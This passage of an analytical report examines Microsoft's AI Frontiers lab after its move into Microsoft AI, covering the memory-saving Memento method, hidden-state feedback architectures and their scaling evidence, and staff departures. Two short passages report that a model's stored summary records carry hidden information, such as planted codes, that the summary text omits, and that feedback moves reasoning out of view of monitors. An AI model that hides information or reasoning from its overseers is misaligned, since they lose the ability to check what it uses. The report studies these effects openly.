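| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 64.7% | 57.3% | 2.41 GB | 1.02 GB |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 71.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% | 2.65 GB | 1.17 GB |
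| Qwen3-32B | 75.2% | 74.1% | 72.6% | 3.24 GB | 1.67 GB |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 67.9% | 59.8% | 55.4% | 3.95 GB | 3.21 GB |

Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, used about half the memory and lost 2.6 points, about one of them from the extra training alone. The smaller Qwen model lost much more. Reinforcement learning brought its score back up to 64.9%, but its peak memory rose to 1.45 GB because it had learned to write longer blocks, which the researchers had to cap.

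Saving memory also made the system faster. With 240 requests at once on a single chip, Qwen3-8B produced 1.75 times as many tokens per second, though the whole batch finished only 1.58 times as fast. Not every problem benefited. On one, the model wrote 31,000 tokens instead of 10,000 and used more memory over the whole run than it would have without Memento, even though its peak memory use was lower.

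The model's stored record of a summary holds information that the summary's words leave out. The model computes this record while it can still see the full block, and the record retains some information from it. When Kontonis and colleagues kept the words but recomputed the record without the block, accuracy on an earlier AIME contest fell from 66% to 51%, though this probably exaggerates the effect because the model had never trained under those conditions. They also hid random five-digit codes in blocks of working. A small network could recover 60% to 70% of the digits from the stored record of the summary, even though the summary's words had nothing to do with the code. Someone who reads only the summaries will therefore miss some of the information the model uses.

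Microsoft's leaders wanted to reduce the cost of serving customers, which Memento addresses directly. The strongest objection is that newer architectures may already save much of the same memory. In Olmo 3, a model from Ai2, 24 of the 32 layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, so deleting older blocks frees little memory in those layers. Memento reduced Olmo 3's memory use by less than a fifth, as the table shows.

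Kontonis and colleagues released the data and code. Their results on models from three organisations suggest that the method works with more than one model design. But they ran all of those tests themselves, and no other developer seems to have announced using Memento in a product.

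## Can a change of architecture replace a larger model?

Langford's main evidence that research is worthwhile comes from the full-bandwidth transformer, which he and his colleagues published in August 2026, and from ByteDance's experiments on a similar design. He thinks those experiments suggest that a model with this change might match an ordinary model twice its size. Two outside groups have tested the change or a similar one and found lower prediction errors, so it does seem to help. But the benefit was much smaller than that of doubling a model's size. One of the groups estimated that it was equivalent to about 14% more parameters.

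### What a standard model throws away

When a transformer writes text, the latest token enters the bottom layer as a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer revises the list, and the top layer produces the hidden state that the model uses to predict the next token. Once the software has sampled that token, its embedding enters the bottom layer and the process repeats.

Very little of the hidden state gets through this step. The model that Wang and colleagues tested has a hidden state of 1,536 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so the choice of one token carries at most log₂ 100,352, or about 17 bits. The KV cache also stores the model's earlier work, but each layer can read only what the layers below it produced, so the lowest layers get the earlier text in a half-processed form. If the model computes a useful result near the top of the stack, it has to write the result out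 in words or compute it again.

The full-bandwidth transformer sends the hidden state back to the bottom along with the token. If eₜ is the new token's embedding and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state that produced the token, the input to the first layer is

uₜ = (W_H hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much of each entry reaches the first layer. If multiplying the hidden state by W_H gives (4, −2, 6) and the token sets the multipliers to (0.5, 1, 0), the first layer receives (2, −2, 0).

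Wang and colleagues chose this formula to make it hard for the model to ignore the hidden state and read only the token. In a small test, adding the two worked just as well, so the exact formula probably doesn't matter much. The method adds two matrix multiplications per generated token, and in their speed test the model generated 209 tokens a second instead of 214.

They also checked that useful information reaches the model's lowest level. They gave the model short texts that stated a required count and a completed count (such as 4 and 9), followed by some irrelevant lines and a colon. They then used a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal values at the colon, whether the two counts matched. Without feedback, the classifier was near chance at the lowest level, because the input there was just a colon. With feedback, it was right 99.6% of the time. The researchers point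 out that this shows the information is available, not that the model uses it.

### Training with several passes

A model with feedback seems bound to train slowly, as a recurrent network does, because each position depends on the finished hidden state of the one before. Angela Fan and colleagues had already fed hidden states from deep layers back to later tokens in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020), but their model had to process its training text one token at a time.

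Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the model over the same text more than once. After an ordinary first pass, they shift every hidden state one place to the right, combine it with the embedding there and run the whole text again in parallel. A third pass uses the hidden states from the second. After k passes, a hidden state can affect the input up to k − 1 tokens later. Training lowers the prediction error of every pass, including the first, so the model still works with the feedback switched off.

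An extra pass takes about as much computation as the first, so the researchers trained normally for the first 75% of the run and added passes only in the last quarter. When no batch had more than two passes, a model trained on 200 billion tokens did well at two passes, but its error became unstable with more. This was worrying because a model that writes a long answer feeds its state back hundreds or thousands of times. The researchers then gave 3% of the batches a third pass. The error stayed flat for 30 passes, and the process was still stable after 1,000.

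Nobody seems to know why so few three-pass batches were enough. In a longer run of 400 billion tokens, the same mixture became unstable again, and the researchers fixed it by using either four passes in the final stage or three throughout the last quarter. So the 3% figure is more a lucky setting than a rule, and a developer would have to search for a new one before each much larger run.

### Which runs support which claims

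According to the paper's abstract, the models match or approach standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. The introduction gives the figure as twice as many, in two settings. In prediction error and multiple-choice tests, the model had to read the prompt two or three times, with feedback on the later readings, to match the standard models. In written answers to maths and programming problems, one or two readings were enough, and on some tasks the model came close to standard models trained on up to five times as many tokens.

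All the main models had 1 billion parameters. The table gives scores after further training to follow instructions. Training compute counts each pretraining token once per pass, and the full-bandwidth models process each prompt twice.

| Model | Tokens | Training cost | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 200 billion | 200 billion | 62.9% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 38.6% |
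| Full-bandwidth | 200 billion | 256 billion | 67.6% | 45.6% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| Standard | 400 billion | 400 billion | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Full-bandwidth, cheaper schedule | 400 billion | 512 billion | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 41.7% |
| Full-bandwidth, dearer schedule | 400 billion | 600 billion | 73.1% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| Standard | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |

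(The first two tests are mathematics and the last two programming.)

The second and third rows best support the "twice the tokens" claim. The full-bandwidth model is slightly worse at mathematics and slightly better at programming. The larger full-bandwidth models do about as well overall as a standard model trained on a trillion tokens, which is a stronger result than the introduction's main claim.

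Most of the gaps that matter here are smaller than the margin of error, which is more than four points for a score of 48% on MATH-500's 500 questions. The trillion-token model also trained with batches four times as large, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Feedback made hardly any difference on tests of following instructions and of writing, and before the final training it did not consistently help on MATH-500 either.

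### What the training saving comes to

The cheaper schedule uses one pass for 75% of the batches, two for 22% and three for 3%, so the average is

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 passes

If a model uses c times as much computation per training token as a standard model, but matches a standard model trained on m times as many tokens, it saves a fraction 1 − c/m of the training computation. With c = 1.28, the saving is 15% when m is 1.5 and 36% when m is 2.

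The 36% figure compares the 200-billion-token full-bandwidth model with the 400-billion-token standard one, and it doesn't apply to every run. A 100-billion-token model in the same study had three passes throughout the last quarter of its training, so it used 1.5 times as much compute per token, and a 10-billion-token model had three passes throughout. The lower-compute 400-billion-token run used the 1.28 schedule. Judging by that schedule, it is also the run whose feedback became unstable when the researchers ran extra passes, though it still wrote good answers.

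The table's training totals also leave out the final 18 billion tokens, which extended the models' context and taught them to follow instructions. The full-bandwidth models made three passes over these tokens, and the standard models made one. With this stage included and each pass counted, the full-bandwidth models processed 310 billion tokens, 26% fewer than the standard models' 418 billion. Including this stage would change the comparison less in a longer training run.

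Wang and colleagues did not train a standard model with exactly 256 billion tokens' worth of computation, which would have been the natural test. But the standard model trained on 400 billion tokens used 56% more computation than that and only matched the feedback model. At equal computation and size, the feedback model would presumably have performed better.

One training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three, roughly in proportion to the number of passes. At these speeds, the schedule that uses less compute takes about 1.30 times as long as ordinary training.

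### Why matching a bigger model is worth more

By a common rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 6N arithmetic operations for each token in training and about 2N for each token it generates. Training the same model on twice as many tokens doubles the training cost but doesn't change the cost of each answer, because N stays the same. A method that gets the same result without the extra tokens therefore saves money once, in training.

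A model twice the size costs twice as much for every token it generates, so matching it with the smaller model would halve that cost. Training would cost 36% less at 1.28 passes, as before, because the extra passes offset some of the saving. So even if ByteDance's result is what Langford takes it to be, he slightly overstates the saving on training when he talks of halving both costs.

The results from his own group concern tokens. For the claim about size he relies on ByteDance.

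### ByteDance's Recycler

*Recycler* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) started from an observation about multi-token prediction, in which a small extra network guesses several tokens ahead. This network received the main model's hidden state and had only about 2% as many parameters as the main model, yet its prediction error was comparable to that of a separate model about a quarter of the main model's size. The hidden state evidently contributed much of this accuracy, so *Recycler* also feeds it back into the main model, together with the token's embedding, through a small adapter. The design is close to the full-bandwidth transformer, but it adds the hidden state to the embedding instead of using switches.

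They tried it in pretraining, continued pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Adding it earlier gave larger gains. According to the paper's abstract, it still outperformed models with two to three times as many parameters when added at later stages, and the benefit was greatest in reasoning and mathematics.

Langford's "twice the size" is therefore at the lower end of ByteDance's range. The abstract does not specify the sizes of the models or whether the comparison holds outside reasoning and mathematics. A company that needs a model for maths problems might halve its running costs this way, but it might not if the model must also answer questions about obscure facts, since there is no obvious reason why feedback would give a model more room to store them.

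The result comes from outside Microsoft, but ByteDance has a stake in its own method. It is also surprising enough to need an independent check.

### Two outside tests

Five days after Langford's post, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) published *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, which compared models with and without additive feedback. They trained models of 60 million to 778 million parameters and tuned both versions at each size and amount of data. Most training steps used two passes but adjusted the model only through the second, so training with feedback took only 1.20 to 1.27 times as much compute as ordinary training.

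They then fitted one scaling law to both versions. In slightly simplified form, it is

L = 0.5 + [(1.75 / (v × n)^0.112)^3.75 + (1.40 / d^0.126)^3.75]^(1/3.75)

L is the prediction error, n is the number of parameters in hundreds of millions, and d is the number of training tokens in tens of billions, with repeated tokens counting for less. The value of v is 1 for a standard model and about 1.14 for a model with feedback, rising slightly with model size and the amount of data. Adding feedback therefore lowers the error about as much as adding 14% more parameters would.

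That agrees with matching twice the tokens, although the two results look very different. The power of 3.75 makes the larger of the two terms dominate. When a small model has already seen plenty of text, its size limits it, so more text barely helps, and even a modest gain in effective size has the same effect as adding a great many tokens. For 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the formula implies that a model with feedback should match a standard one trained on about 1.7 times as many tokens. For 400 billion tokens, it gives about 2.3 times as many. These figures are close to what Wang and colleagues found with different data and a different form of feedback.

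The same arithmetic counts against the stronger claim. By this formula, a standard model with 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens would need more than 100 times as many tokens to match a model twice its size. The formula is unreliable that far outside the range of the experiments, but it suggests that, for models of this kind, matching a model twice the size is much harder than matching one trained on twice the tokens.

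The Microsoft paper left open whether the extra computation would be better used on a larger standard model. Huang and colleagues found that, for prediction error alone, it would. A standard model about 1.2 times as large takes the same computation to train and had a slightly lower error, by 0.006 to 0.012, throughout the range they used for the fit. But it takes 1.2 times as much computation to run.

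Feedback does much better if the size is fixed, perhaps because the model has to fit on a phone. The alternative is then to use the computation to train for longer on the same text. With a budget equal to two ordinary passes through the data, feedback needed 8% more computation than longer training at 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter. It needed 15% to 18% less at 100 tokens per parameter and 44% to 48% less at 400. Many small models train on more than 400 tokens per parameter, so this is probably where the method is most useful.

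The full-bandwidth transformer itself did less well in the other test. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (December 2026), Xiong, Chen and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 1.6 billion to 4.0 billion parameters, of which only 61 million to 162 million were active for each token. They added feedback in the last quarter of training, with two passes. At the smallest size, the full-bandwidth transformer matched a standard model trained on 1.18 times as many tokens. But it took about 1.25 times as much compute to train as a standard model on the same number of tokens, so training the standard model on more tokens was the more efficient choice.

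Wang and colleagues had trained their models on texts that switch from ordinary input to feedback partway through, so that a model could read the prompt once and use feedback only while writing. When Xiong and colleagues included this step, it raised the error by 0.010, cancelling most of the 0.013 reduction that feedback had achieved. Without the step, the model did worse than a standard one when it had to alternate repeatedly between reading and writing, as in a conversation.

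Their own design, which lets every layer read the deeper layers' results from the previous token, avoided this problem. It gave the same benefit as training on 1.38 times as many tokens, with about the same training compute. They had an interest in beating the older method, but their result still supports the general idea. It also suggests that the lab's version was a decent first attempt but not the best form of it.

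The table puts the various claims on one scale. A negative saving means that feedback costs more than the standard model it matches.

| What feedback matches | Training cost per token | Saving in training | Saving per token written | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.18 times the tokens | 1.25 | −6% | None | Xiong and colleagues |
| 1.5 times the tokens | 1.28 | 15% | None | Wang and colleagues |
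| Twice the tokens | 1.28 | 36% | None | Wang and colleagues |
| 1.14 times the size | 1.20 | −5% | 12% | Huang and colleagues |
| Twice the size | 1.28 (assumed) | 36% | 50% | Langford, citing ByteDance |

For a company that spends equal amounts on training and running a model, the total saving is about 3.5% if feedback helps as much as adding 14% more parameters, and about 43% if it helps as much as doubling them. These figures ignore the cost of reading each prompt a second time, which could be significant for an agent that reads long documents and writes little.

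A 3.5% saving would still be worth a lot to a company that spends billions of dollars. But engineers would have to weigh it against many other possible improvements, whereas halving running costs would be hard to ignore.

### Would the gain last at larger sizes?

All this evidence comes from small models, and the gain could disappear at larger sizes. The largest full-bandwidth transformer for which the lab has published results had 1 billion parameters, while Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion on each token.

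So far there is little sign here that a change of architecture can replace a larger model. The next table shows how far feedback lowered prediction error in tests by Xiong and colleagues. "Improved" refers to a model that already had attention residuals, a better way of combining its layers.

| Total parameters | Full-bandwidth, standard model | Full-bandwidth, improved model | Their own design, standard model |
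| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 billion | 0.0130 | 0.0088 | 0.0244 |
| 2.6 billion | 0.0139 | 0.0100 | 0.0230 |
| 4.0 billion | 0.0134 | 0.0085 | 0.0218 |

The full-bandwidth transformer's gain holds steady as the models grow, and their own design's gain falls only a little. A steady gain saves more computation in larger models, because each further reduction in error takes more computation as models improve. Huang and colleagues expect the advantage to grow. Their formula, fitted only to models of up to 271 million parameters, predicted the errors at 778 million to within 0.3%. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it predicts a saving of 45% of the training computation at a fixed size, or 29% if the value of feedback does not rise with size. This is a long extrapolation, though companies make the same kind when they plan a large standard model.

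Less encouragingly, the table also shows that the full-bandwidth transformer's gain was about a third smaller on the improved model, and the gain from additive feedback like Recycler's was about 40% smaller. Feedback and the model's other improvement overlap, so having one reduces the need for the other. A large developer has probably made many improvements already, and some of them may do part of what feedback does. This overlap seems a more serious threat to such methods than model size alone, and only a test inside the developer's own system can measure it.

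### Complications, and the case for waiting

Feedback also makes a model harder to work with after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers often need to compute how likely a model was to write a given answer. With a standard model they can do this for all the tokens at once, but feedback makes each token depend on the hidden state before it. Wang and colleagues found that about three passes give a good approximation, though they had not tried this in reinforcement learning. Reopening a stored conversation raises the same difficulty, and there three passes gave the same most likely next token as the exact computation 99.88% of the time.

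The method also does not currently work with multi-token prediction, which many developers use to make models generate text faster. If a company had to give that up, the lost speed could easily outweigh a 12% saving. Wang and colleagues suggest that next-latent prediction could fill the gap by predicting the future hidden states that feedback requires. They also acknowledge that the model would do more of its reasoning outside the written text, making it harder to monitor.

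However, a developer can limit the loss from a failed attempt. The extra passes begin only in the last quarter of training, so the developer can save the ordinary model at the 75% point and return to it if the feedback becomes unstable. On the cheaper schedule, the developer would lose at most the last stage, which costs about 53% as much as an entire ordinary run. That is a lot of money for the largest models but affordable for a medium-sized one. If the feedback turns out to be useless, the developer can switch it off. With the feedback off, the 200-billion-token model did at least as well as the standard model trained on the same number of tokens on three of the four tests in the first table, and only slightly worse on the fourth.

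Being able to add feedback late also supports the case for waiting. A developer can add it near the end of a run, and *Recycler* still worked when added late, so a company that ignores the idea this year can adopt it next year without starting again. The company would miss some of the gain, because adding it earlier worked better, and would have higher costs in the meantime. But within four months of the lab's paper, two outside groups had publicly tested the idea and one had improved on it, at no cost to Microsoft.

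Microsoft AI had thin evidence that autumn for changing a large model, though enough for a medium-sized test, since starting from an existing model takes little compute. When the lab arrived in early September, the main evidence for the full-bandwidth transformer was a month-old paper by its inventors on models with 1 billion parameters. ByteDance's paper is dated 25 October, less than two weeks before Langford announced that he had left, and the outside tests came later still.

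### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would need at least four models, trained on the same data with equally careful tuning:

- a standard model with, say, 10 billion parameters
- the same model with feedback
- a standard model about 1.25 times as large, which would cost roughly the same to train as the one with feedback
- a standard model twice as large

All four should go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, since ByteDance reports its best results in reasoning. The researchers would have to test knowledge and ordinary conversation as well as mathematics, and measure the computation needed to process prompts. They should also start from the developer's best current design to see how much of the gain remains.

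If the second model matched the fourth on every kind of task, Langford would be right about running costs, and any large developer that had ignored the idea would have made an expensive mistake. If it matched the fourth only in mathematics, the method would still suit specialised reasoning models. If it did no better than the third and cost nearly as much to run, once prompts and lost speed-ups are included, a busy team could reasonably ignore the method.

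A large developer would not have to train all four models from scratch. It may already have standard models of several sizes from fitting its scaling curves, with copies saved partway through training. Most of the new expense would then come from the last quarter of one training run.

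## What is left of the group after the move

The last dated public record of AI Frontiers, from 14 September 2026, shows it with the same name and head as before the move. Langford has since left, and he seems to be the only founding leader who has publicly confirmed leaving. The research on training methods has probably lost the most people, but many of them left before Microsoft moved the lab. On this evidence, "over" seems too strong a word for the whole lab, though it may well be right for the part Langford cared about.

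### The unit and its name

The best evidence that the lab survived as a unit is the September update to its web page, in which Microsoft promised to continue its research. Microsoft would have had little reason to rewrite the page this way if it had planned to split the members among other teams. But a group that has just moved often keeps its name for a while and loses it in the next reorganization. Without control of its own hiring and computing budget, the lab would be a unit mostly in name, and it is unclear whether it kept that control or whom Kamar reported to in Microsoft AI.

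The projects on the page are weaker evidence, because a listing doesn't mean that anyone in the lab is working on the project. Microsoft had saved 124 revisions of the page by summer 2026, roughly one a week since January 2024, so somebody was maintaining it, but not checking it very carefully. The button for Fara led to an announcement of Phi-4, and the one for Magentic-UI led to an article about Magentic-One. EconoTimes found AutoGen listed on the September version, almost a year after Microsoft had stopped adding features to AutoGen.

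In December 2026, one web address for AI Frontiers redirected to the general home page of Microsoft Research. The redirect may be older than the move, so it doesn't show that Microsoft took the lab's page down.

None of this directly contradicts Langford, because he does not specify whether he means the original group or the lab that Microsoft says will continue.

### The founding leaders

Langford writes that every other member of the founding leadership "seems to have come to a similar conclusion". He says this just after explaining that he left and that many people elsewhere can see the value of research, so he probably means that the others have also left or decided to leave. He could also mean only that they agree with him about Microsoft AI, without necessarily leaving.

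He had worked with these people for three years, so he was in a good position to know, and any of them could embarrass him by denying it. But "seems" suggests that he was inferring at least some of this, and he gives no names, dates or new employers.

The table covers the people most likely to have been founding leaders, although it is uncertain whether Amershi, Hosn and Bubeck were.

| Person | Latest dated record | Departure |
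| --- | --- | --- |
| John Langford | His own post, 6 November 2026 | Confirmed, destination not named |
| Ece Kamar | Lab director on the updated page, 14 September 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Ahmed Awadallah | On the lab's staff list, summer 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Saleema Amershi | On the lab's staff list, summer 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Rafah Hosn | On the lab's staff list, summer 2026 | Not confirmed |
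| Sébastien Bubeck | News of his move to OpenAI, October 2024 | Confirmed, but two years before the move |

Kamar matters most here because she ran the lab. The September page gives her title as corporate vice president and lab director, which shows that Microsoft still regarded her as head of the lab about two weeks after the move. She already had that title in July, so it is not a sign that Microsoft AI had promoted her or given her a new job.

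Langford posted almost eight weeks after that update, long enough for someone to have resigned, so the page doesn't prove him wrong. He also doesn't mention Kamar by name. Kamar, Awadallah and Amershi don't seem to have announced departures, but that is only weak evidence that they stayed, since people often say nothing about a new job until they have started it, and some never do. The public evidence doesn't establish whether Kamar has left or has chosen to stay.

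Bubeck's case is another difficulty for the claim. The code behind the lab's page includes his account name in a list that sets the order in which people appear, so he was probably on the lab's staff page at some point. That makes it more likely that he was formally a member. If Langford counts him as a founding leader, at least one of the "similar conclusions" had nothing to do with Microsoft AI's treatment of the lab.

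### How many people had left before the move

The same list of account names roughly shows how quickly the lab's staff was changing anyway. Microsoft does not seem to have removed people when they left. For example, the list includes Chi Wang, who was at Google DeepMind by late 2024.

The visible staff list in summer 2026 had 53 people under "Team". Three have account names beginning with "t-", a prefix Microsoft normally gives to interns, and one appears as a guest. Excluding these four leaves 49, which fits Langford's figure of about 50. Five more people appeared under "Alumni". The ordering list has another 28 names that were under neither heading, excluding interns, a contractor and two apparent duplicates.

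About 33 people had probably left the lab in the 33 months between its founding and July 2026, or about one a month. This count is rough, because some of them may have been only loosely attached to the lab and some may have moved to other teams at Microsoft. The lab still had about 50 members in July 2026, so it must have hired many replacements.

This gives a baseline for judging any departures after the move. Even in an ordinary autumn, one would expect about three people to leave between early September and early December. If people leave independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seven or more departures in three months is

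1 − e⁻³ × (3⁰/0! + 3¹/1! + … + 3⁶/6!) ≈ 3%

If only a handful of researchers announced new jobs, we could conclude very little. Seven or more would suggest that something was wrong, though not conclusively, because friends often leave together and AI companies compete hard for researchers.

Several founding leaders leaving at once would be much stronger evidence. If about one member in 50 left each month, any given member had about a 4% chance of leaving in the two months before Langford's post. If three or four of the leaders had left by then, the move would be by far the most likely explanation.

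The high turnover is another reason not to treat the loss of staff as the end of the lab. AI Frontiers had already replaced a large share of its members before September, and nobody seems to have concluded that it was over. A change in who chooses the research, or in what members may work on, would be better evidence that the lab had ended.

### Which research had people left to do it

Fara was in the best position to survive. The Fara-1.5 paper has 15 authors, and 13 of them were on the lab's staff list that summer. Unless several left in the following weeks, the team arrived at Microsoft AI mostly intact. Its research also suited Microsoft AI's plans, so Microsoft's promise to continue research on agents and models is most credible for Fara.

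Most of the people who worked on Magentic-One and the later studies of agents had also stayed, and Fourney, Bansal, Mozannar and Hua were all on the list. AutoGen had lost more people. Wang and Eric Zhu, its maintainer in 2025, no longer appeared under "Team", and Victor Dibia was among the alumni. Microsoft had already replaced AutoGen with another product, so these losses did little harm to the lab's plans.

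The work on training methods looked much more fragile, even before the move. Kwangjun Ahn and Byron Xu, the first two names on the original Dion paper, were no longer on the list, and Ahn was at NVIDIA by August. Manan Tomar, the second name on the next-latent prediction paper, was also gone, as was Dipendra Misra, who had presented the New York group's work at the January 2024 forum. Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb, who had helped Langford with his post on better learners, were gone too, though Foster was listed in the alumni section. Langford was one of the few people still there who connected the different parts of this research.

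The lab had not necessarily given up on next-latent prediction. In May 2026, Microsoft had nine job postings for AI Frontiers. Most were for work on agents, including agents that improve through self-play and research on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to improve themselves. But one was for a senior researcher on the foundations of generative AI, to study "representations and objectives", a description that also fits next-latent prediction.

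This notice supports Langford's account to some extent. Four months before the move, the lab was still trying to hire people for the kind of research that he says Microsoft AI would not consider. The notice also makes the earlier departures look more like ordinary turnover, with the lab planning to replace those who left, and less like a decision to end the work. A similar notice from Microsoft AI would be better evidence of its interest than the general promise on the web page, because hiring someone means paying a salary.

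Langford writes that he "situated my folks as best I could" before leaving, presumably meaning that he tried to find suitable positions for the people who worked for him. He doesn't say whether those positions were in Microsoft AI, in Microsoft Research or at other companies, so it's unclear whether any of them still work together on training methods. If they are now in separate teams, the programme may have ended even if they all have good jobs.

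### Why new papers are slow evidence

Judging the research by its publications will take longer, because papers appear long after the work. The lab's page dates *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the study of where web agents fail, to April 2026, but the conference that accepted it met in October, a month after the move. A count of the lab's conference papers that autumn would therefore include research that was mostly finished while the lab was still part of Microsoft Research.

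Langford gave his keynote at the same conference while the lab belonged to Microsoft AI, but the timing likewise doesn't show whether Microsoft AI supported the work he described.

Microsoft's own list of publications can lag even further. In summer 2026, the first paper on the lab's page, which seems to put the latest additions at the top, was *TEMPURA*, from May 2025. A paper added to the page in late 2026 might therefore be an old one.

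Affiliations need similar care, because researchers usually give the employer for whom they did the work and may add a new one. An autumn paper from "Microsoft Research" doesn't show that its authors stayed there, and one from "Microsoft AI" may report experiments from the spring. The clearest sign that the programme is continuing would be a paper on something that did not exist before September, such as a comparison with a model released in October. Since papers reach a conference about six months after their first version, many such papers would not appear at one before spring 2027.

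Code can appear faster, but new activity would mean different things for each of the three main projects. Outsiders can contribute to AutoGen, and Microsoft now describes it as a community project, so its repository could be busy even if nobody from the lab works on it. Changes to Dion could come from former members, or from users who need it to run on new chips. A new generation of Fara would be much stronger evidence, since training one requires computing power, a large set of new examples and a team. But outsiders would notice only if Microsoft AI released the model publicly.

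### The end of internships

Langford's most specific statement about the lab's future is that there will be no internships with the people there in the coming year. He was still in close contact with them and had no obvious reason to get this wrong, but he doesn't explain the decision. Microsoft AI may have cancelled the internships because it didn't want the research, or because the lab had just moved and nobody knew what an intern would do the following summer. His statement covers only his former colleagues, so Microsoft AI may still have interns on other teams.

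Three of the nine job notices in May were for research interns, including two for work on foundation models and platforms for learning agents. The records behind the page list six intern-style accounts, including one for Noah Amsel, the Dion3 paper's first author. So an intern probably led the work on one of the three inventions Langford chose to represent the New York research.

A doctoral intern can spend a summer on an idea that may fail, and brings university methods the lab might not otherwise hear about. Internships also let the lab see how someone works before offering a permanent job. A year without interns won't stop the existing staff from publishing, but it will make it harder to replace the people who leave, who have numbered about one a month. The agent teams can probably hire experienced engineers instead. There are far fewer candidates for research on new training objectives,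 and many of them are still at universities.
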